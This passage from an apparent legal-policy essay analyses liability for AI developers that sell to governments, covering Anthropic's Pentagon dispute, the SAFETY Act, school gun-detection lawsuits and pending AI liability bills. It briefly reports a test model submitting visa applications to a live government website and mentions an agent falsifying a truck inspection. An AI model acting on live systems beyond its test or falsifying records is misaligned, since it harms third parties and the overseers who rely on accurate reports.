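| Foreign civilian hurt in a strike | Almost never | Identifying the software, political questions, state secrets | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.007 | $0.14 million |
| US soldier hurt by a system error | No | *Boyle*, state secrets, political questions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.063 | $1.26 million |
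| US resident detained on a false match | Often | The officer's own decision, limits on claims without physical injury | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | $2 million |

The developer does not take the precaution in any of the three cases. It would not do so even if courts abolished every defense and the government reimbursed nothing, because s would then equal q, which is below 0.5 in each row. The most useful reforms would therefore raise q, for example by requiring military and police systems to record what the software showed and by telling injured people that it was involved. Such records would not help Barakat much unless a court let his lawyers see them.

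### "Any lawful use"

A developer can also reduce harm by forbidding dangerous uses in its contract. Anthropic did this when it sold its Claude models to the Pentagon, which began using them in 2024. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons ban partly by arguing that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

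In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would let the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if its developer objects. On February 24 he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

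President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. Three days later, and eight days after the refusal, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By contrast, Winston Hencely was still waiting for a trial almost ten years after the bombing at Bagram.

Other developers took the work, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within days. Its published terms allow the model to be used for all lawful purposes. They bar it from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could narrow that limit by rewriting its policy, although OpenAI said it would also keep running its own safety filters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*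 (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved all of its Maven work off Claude, and that Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

### The federal AI clause

Civilian agencies have also taken more control over the terms on which they buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, adopted a standard clause for language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause overrides any conflicting company policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer therefore can't rely on a published usage policy that contradicts it.

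The clause lets the government test the model for safety and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This cap does not limit what injured outsiders can claim.

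The duty to report creates evidence that a victim might later obtain, and an agency that reads a report can stop using the model. But if the agency keeps using it, that may count as approval under *Boyle*, which could help the developer avoid liability. Because the duty concerns changes, it may not cover a fault that was present when the agency bought the model.

### Should a developer answer for uses it cannot forbid?

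Tort law generally puts responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm. If the Pentagon can use a model for any lawful purpose, the developer does not choose the target, the weapon or how many people check the result. The developer often doesn't know these details, because the work is classified.

A developer that objects midway through a contract may not be free to stop work. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard federal terms require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved, so stopping could put it in breach. Stopping could also hurt its performance ratings, which agencies consult when they award new work. Trope thinks both risks may have influenced Google's decision to finish its Maven contract. Making a company pay for decisions it could not refuse to carry out would raise its costs without preventing many accidents.

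The argument for liability is that the developer still chooses the training data, decides what to test and knows more than the Pentagon about how the model fails. Ordinary manufacturers can't control their customers either, but a company that makes power saws still has to design them for users' foreseeable mistakes. The developer also agreed to the contract's terms and was paid. Granting immunity to developers that give up control would give them a reason to do so.

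Liability could also influence the Pentagon through the price. Suppose allowing one extra use adds $20 million a year of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for all of that harm would charge $20 million more for unrestricted use, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether the use was worth that much. A developer with a liability share of 0.063 would charge only $1.26 million more, so the price would reflect little of the harm. This works only if the two sides can bargain over the price. A buyer that can threaten to exclude a company from other work may get the extra use at no extra charge.

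The better rule separates how the military chooses to use a model from how well the model performs. The developer of targeting software should not be liable if a commander sends a drone against a bridge knowing that people are crossing it, but it should be liable if the software wrongly reports the bridge as empty because the developer never tested it at night. This holds even if the Pentagon struck a use restriction out of the contract, because the developer could still have tested the software.

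The model and its use are hard to separate when the use makes the model dangerous. A language model that summarizes documents well may be a bad choice for picking targets, and a developer that sells it for "any lawful use" cannot say it never expected that use. The developer could protect itself by testing the foreseeable military uses and telling the Pentagon in writing which ones the model is unfit for. An official who had the authority to ignore that warning, and did so, would then be responsible for the choice.

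### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged in her court. On August 27, she ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech and permanently barred it from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

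The other law, passed in 2018, lets an agency exclude a supplier because of the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology to disrupt it. Cases under this law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which declined in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of wartime procurement, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

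On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

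The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in knowing that its software will not refuse an order mid-operation, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. That interest justifies buying from another company, but it does not by itself show that an openly stated restriction is comparable to sabotage. In its October 13 request for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling threatens every defense contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

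The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. Until it rules, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite Lin's decision.

The exclusion covers both Anthropic's own sales to the Pentagon and contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for accounting may decide that keeping it isn't worth the risk.

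### Which developers can refuse

For the vaccine maker Emergent, the threat of losing government work was a possible substitute for tort liability. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used that threat against a restriction the company had adopted partly for safety. The threat pushes a developer toward whatever the buyer wants, so it improves safety only when the buyer wants safety.

The threat of losing Pentagon contracts can outweigh even full liability. Suppose a use restriction prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, but the Pentagon would cancel contracts over it that earn the developer $50 million a year. A developer liable for all the harm would still drop the restriction, because keeping it would cost $30 million a year more than it saved.

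Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue comes from private customers. It might also have lost customers and employees who supported the restrictions if it had given in. Its legal form helps too, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Even so, the company warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, however the courts rule.

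A developer that depends on the state has much less choice. Anduril might not survive if the Pentagon excluded it as it excluded Anthropic. Anduril's managers would know this, so they would probably never propose a restriction, and there would be no public dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision may already be making contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon.

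The Pentagon can also come to depend on a developer. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Palantir could be locked in for a decade if Maven became the military's main platform for command and control. That would give Palantir bargaining power that the suppliers of language models lack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that his priority was to have several. A military that can switch between models can drop one that makes dangerous mistakes, but also one whose developer objects to a use. Palantir could use its bargaining power to insist on safeguards, but its managers have little financial reason to do so while liability costs the company so little.

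### What insurers can cover

The largest AI accidents might cause more damage than any of these companies could pay for. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list every serious possibility. This makes the warning weak evidence of how much coverage insurers would sell. But it does show a leading developer publicly admitting that insurance may not solve its judgment-proof problem.

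A smaller developer that sells mainly to the state would reach that limit much sooner. Suppose it has $500 million in assets and can buy $300 million of insurance. If one of its military systems caused $5 billion of harm, $4.2 billion would go unpaid even if every victim won in court. An insurer that covered only the first $300 million would have little reason to raise its premium to reflect harm above that amount.

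## The SAFETY Act and the AI liability proposals of 2026

Congress has already limited what suppliers of anti-terrorism products can owe to the amount their insurance covers. After September 11, 2001, security companies complained that they could not buy enough insurance to sell their products safely. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002 (the SAFETY Act), which capped their liability but did not promise public money to anyone they injured.

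### Designation and Certification

The SAFETY Act (Department of Homeland Security, *Safety Act Legislation*, 2002) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security grant "Designation" to a product, service or piece of software. The Secretary considers, among other things, whether the US government already uses the technology, whether the seller faces extraordinarily large liability, and whether the seller would probably withhold the technology without protection. The technology must have been designed, modified or procured specifically to fight terrorism or limit the damage it causes. The word "procured" could matter for AI, because a general-purpose model might qualify if an agency bought it to screen for threats.

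Designation limits a seller's liability in lawsuits arising from an act of terrorism. The seller must carry a set amount of insurance, and its total liability cannot exceed that amount. Courts cannot award punitive damages. They can award damages for pain and suffering only to people with physical injuries, and only in proportion to the seller's responsibility. Victims must sue in federal court, and any compensation they receive from other sources reduces their award.

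The cap also covers claims for contribution or indemnity, so a customer that pays victims cannot recover more than the capped amount from the developer. But the customer may not have to pay victims at all. Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* reports that Designation removes customers' liability to third parties for claims arising from terrorism.

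Suppose the $2 billion accident in the earlier example were a terrorist attack that the developer's system failed to stop, and the required insurance were $100 million. The $10 million precaution, which lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point, would then reduce expected payments by only $1 million a year. The insurer would keep that saving unless it lowered the premium. Victims would recover at most 5 percent of their losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government pays people harmed by a nuclear contractor, but under the SAFETY Act, victims bear all losses above the cap.

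The cap can also fall when a technology becomes harder to insure. The department cannot require a developer to buy more coverage than private insurers reasonably offer, or coverage so expensive that it would unreasonably distort the product's price. If insurers exclude more AI risks, a developer may therefore owe less for the same harm.

Certification goes further. The department reviews the design and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. If the department certifies the technology, courts presume that the government contractor defense applies, even if the seller's customer was a private company. A victim can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department during the review.

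Certification has one safety advantage over *Boyle*, because it requires the seller to conduct safety and hazard analyses and submit them. The seller therefore has to look for faults at least once, although it has less reason to keep looking after certification.

### Who decides what counts as terrorism

The act defines terrorism broadly. The attack must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft and ships elsewhere), and use a weapon or another method meant to cause mass destruction or to harm American citizens or institutions. The text requires no political motive, so a school shooting could qualify. But the protection applies only if the Secretary determines that the attack meets the definition.

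No court had tested the act's protections as of December 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense* (2015). In 2017, a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, seeking a ruling that the act barred their claims because its security contractor held Certification. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled with the victims for $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied.

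A developer therefore cannot be sure of its protection when it decides how much to spend on safety. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the Secretary would declare a future attack to be terrorism, it has to plan for both capped and uncapped liability, which preserves some incentive to invest in safety. This discretion also lets the Secretary reduce victims' compensation after they are hurt, when the Secretary's own department may have vetted the technology that failed.

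### Weapons detection in public schools

Public schools have become large customers for AI that looks for weapons, and several suppliers have SAFETY Act protection. Evolv makes walk-through and bag scanners. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that looks for guns in footage from existing cameras. The table draws on the Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* list and its 2025 update, the department's list of *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*, an announcement from Omnilert (2025), and Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation*.

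| Product | Status | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner | Designation | To March 2027 |
| Evolv eXpedite, a bag scanner | Designation | To January 2028 under its 2025 approval |
| Omnilert Gun Detect, camera software | Designation | Announced March 2025 |
| ZeroEyes, camera software | Designation | To mid-2029 |
| ROC Watch and VOLT AI, camera software | Trial-stage Designation | Normally no more than three years |
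| Garrett PD-6500i, a conventional metal detector | Designation and Certification | To March 2027 |

None of the AI products in the table has Certification, so their makers get the cap but not the presumed contractor defense.

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv weapons scanner and stabbed another student. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cited the attack when it sued Evolv in November 2024. It accused the company of falsely claiming that its scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless items. The FTC said school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity after the stabbing, which produced a 50 percent false alarm rate. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it imposed no fine and provided no compensation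 to the injured student.

Evolv Express kept its Designation. The FTC examined what Evolv had told its customers, whereas Homeland Security assessed whether the scanner was useful against terrorism. Even so, Designation is weak evidence that a scanner will find the weapons students bring to school.

Omnilert faces two lawsuits, one for failing to detect a gun and one for reporting a gun that did not exist. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. On May 1, 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its software, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He says the system failed to detect the handgun before the first shot.

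Omnilert blames the school district's choice of which cameras would run the software. It points out that the same camera later detected guns drawn by police officers, as WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports. The district has since put Omnilert's software on more cameras and bought a second detection system. Those steps may make its schools safer, but the expansion also gave Omnilert more work from the customer whose students its software had failed to protect.

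The second case began on October 20, 2025, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun while Taki Allen and his friends were waiting for a ride home from football practice. The four teenagers say that police arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, although officials had already canceled the alert. They sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the teenagers, says they accuse the company of negligence and want punitive damages. They also want a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

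Omnilert will probably argue that the alert went through human review and that officials caused the harm by mishandling the cancellation. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the company's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school, whose officials decide whether to involve the police. Because Omnilert's staff take part in the review, it is harder for the company to put all the blame on its customer. Baltimore County spends $560,000 a year on the system, which covered all 165 of its schools by spring 2024.

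The SAFETY Act could affect the Nashville case but is unlikely to affect the Baltimore one. If the Secretary declared the Antioch shooting an act of terrorism, and Omnilert's protection extended back to the date of the shooting, Henin would have to sue in federal court and the liability cap would apply. No such declaration appears to be public. The Baltimore case involved no attack at Kenwood, so ordinary Maryland law applies.

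This difference could distort how a developer sets its software. Suppose that at a sensitive setting, missed guns cause $4 million of expected harm a year and false alarms cause $3 million. At a less sensitive setting, missed guns cause $8 million and false alarms $1 million. The sensitive setting causes less total harm, $7 million against $9 million, so a fully liable developer would choose it. If a cap made the developer pay for only a quarter of the harm from missed guns but all the harm from false alarms, it would pay $4 million at the sensitive setting and $3 million at the less sensitive one, so it would choose the setting that misses more guns.

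School districts could correct this by demanding the sensitive setting, and most would probably worry more about a missed gun than a false alarm. Victims of false alarms may also struggle to win damages without a physical injury. But the act gives the developer the wrong incentive wherever these pressures are weak.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

The SAFETY Act limits liability for technology meant to prevent disasters, whereas Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI backed in 2026, would protect developers whose AI causes them. The bill covers "frontier models", defined as models that cost more than $100 million in computation to train. Their developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage, from causes such as a chemical weapon built with the model's help. To qualify, a developer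 must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The immunity therefore covers ordinary negligence, and only when the harm is very large. A careless developer could owe damages if its model injured 99 people but nothing if it injured 100. The reports might help outsiders notice bad practice, and a company that ignored its own protocol might count as reckless. But neither replaces the incentive that negligence liability gives developers to take precautions their protocols do not mention.

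The protection does not depend on who the developer's customers are, but the bill offers an alternative to its publication rules for developers that have a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Developers that already work closely with the federal government would probably find such an agreement easier to get. An Illinois law could not stop victims elsewhere from using another US state's tort law, so full protection would require similar laws across the country or one from Congress.

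### Overriding the laws of US states

Several federal proposals would displace US states' AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override those that unduly burden AI and that it prevent US states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. US states would keep their generally applicable laws and could still set rules for their own purchases of AI. A US state could therefore require safety terms as a customer that it could not impose as a regulator. Those terms would do little for people injured by another customer's system.

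Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it proved an imminent catastrophic risk in court. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

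A federal law that overrides state regulation may or may not also override state tort law, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injured patients' tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block a claim over a propeller. The wording of an AI bill could therefore determine whether d, the chance that no defense defeats a claim, stays the same or falls to zero for every developer, whoever its customers are. A clause expressly preserving tort claims would remove most of the doubt.

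By December, sentiment in Congress had shifted against preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI (SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER), none of which would override stronger state laws. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts first, US states should use this opening and may have a moral duty to do so.

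### Treating AI as a product

Other bills would make developers pay more often. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about performance. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could help someone falsely accused of fraud by benefits software. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to the organization using its system.

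According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The earlier example, in which an agent falsifies a truck inspection at a military base, fits this description. The injured cook might no longer have to prove which test the developer should have run, depending on how strict the final rule is.

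Neither proposal would necessarily change the result when the government is the customer. *Boyle* displaces state law, so a victim suing under a federal right could argue that the defense no longer applies. But Scalia suggested in *Boyle* that the defense might also apply to claims under a federal statute on deaths at sea. If Congress wants these bills to cover developers that sell to the state, it should say expressly which contractor defenses survive. It would also have to decide whether agencies can reimburse developers for damages, because a strict rule has no effect on a fully indemnified developer.

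Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability may not work, could reduce open-source development, and might push AI companies to take over their customers' business. The last effect could extend to government, because a developer that has to pay for whatever goes wrong would rather operate the system itself than leave it to a poorly trained agency. That could make the system safer, but it would also make the agency more dependent on the developer.

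### Bessent's promise and the November advice

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give AI laboratories "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He said the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. A week later, he again said that the government would not be a liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

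Bessent was partly answering Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had just proposed that AI companies slow down together and had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so this looks like a request for protection from antitrust suits, not from suits by people injured by AI. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill was a much better example of what Bessent opposed. His remarks to the committee also concerned new exemptions and did not address the contractor defenses, indemnities and liability caps that a government supplier can already use.

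The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in September 2026, first threatened companies that hid problems. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, the task force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-November it tried encouragement, advising agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months so that more companies would voluntarily report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by Emergent, a software company unrelated to the vaccine maker.

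Regulatory liability means the penalties and enforcement actions a company faces from government agencies. It is separate from tort liability, and an agency cannot waive a private person's right to sue. If every agency followed the November advice, the FTC might decline to bring a case like the one against Evolv, but the Baltimore teenagers could still sue Omnilert.

The advice could affect tort suits indirectly, because a report might help victims prove that a developer knew about a fault. That would raise q, but only if victims can obtain the report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing the reporting process, and his department is also a major customer. As with the reports that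 the federal AI clause requires, a supplier might later argue that the Pentagon had approved a reported fault by continuing to use the system. To prevent this, the rules could state that receiving a report does not count as approving a design.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union, by contrast, adopted a new product liability directive in 2024 that expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a developer refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Member countries can't let companies limit this liability by contract.

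The directive has no general defense for following a customer's specification. A maker can escape liability by proving that compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. This would protect a developer if a statute required the dangerous feature, but not if a ministry merely wrote it into a purchase contract. Under EU law, the maker of a helicopter hatch like the one in *Boyle* could use this defense only if a law required the hatch to open outward.

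A developer that supplies only a component has another defense if the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Suppose an army builds its own drone and tells a developer exactly how to adapt a navigation model for it. The army might count as the manufacturer, in which case the developer could argue that the army's instructions caused the defect. A developer that sells the complete drone would not have this defense. The directive also lets makers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict that defense. Developers of new AI systems will probably rely on it often.

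The directive would not have helped most victims of Horizon or MiDAS. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Students held at gunpoint after a false alarm could claim for diagnosed trauma but not for humiliation alone. Each country's ordinary tort law still governs claims outside the directive.

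### Do governments shield the suppliers they depend on?

A government that cannot replace a supplier has a reason to protect it from liability. In 1976 vaccine makers refused to deliver swine flu vaccine until Congress took over their liability. The Army indemnified KBR within weeks of deciding it needed the company in Iraq. Under the SAFETY Act, one of the reasons for granting protection is that the seller is likely to refuse to supply without it. A contractors' lawyer quoted in American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* called the act "a big carrot" and advised officials to mention it when inviting bids.

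But governments also protect companies they do not depend on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and internet platforms among the technologies that have benefited from limits on liability. The government was the main buyer of the vaccines and a major customer for launches, but it was not a major customer of social media companies. The Department of Homeland Security has also granted SAFETY Act protection to the Houston Astros baseball team for its stadium security program. A wish to encourage an industry, together with effective lobbying, can explain many of these protections without assuming that the government depended on the companies.

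Governments do not always protect the suppliers they depend on. Parliament gave Fujitsu no immunity even though Britain could not replace its Horizon system for years, but ministers also struggled to make the company pay. The Army had bought earplugs in bulk from Aearo, and Aearo's owner, 3M, still had to settle with the soldiers. No study appears to have compared how often governments protect suppliers they need with how often they protect others, and in most of the best-known examples the supplier got the protection it wanted.

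The evidence better supports the conclusion that the government is more likely to protect a supplier from liability when it wants something quickly and the supplier can credibly refuse to provide it. The vaccine makers of 1976 could refuse because they had other products to sell. A developer that sells only to armies and police forces can't credibly threaten to refuse, because it would have no other business. It would have more bargaining power if the government could not replace it, as might happen with Palantir and Maven. Officials who wanted to keep such a supplier after a fatal error could do so without a new statute, by renewing its contract, approving the faulty design or agreeing to reimburse it for the next judgment against it.
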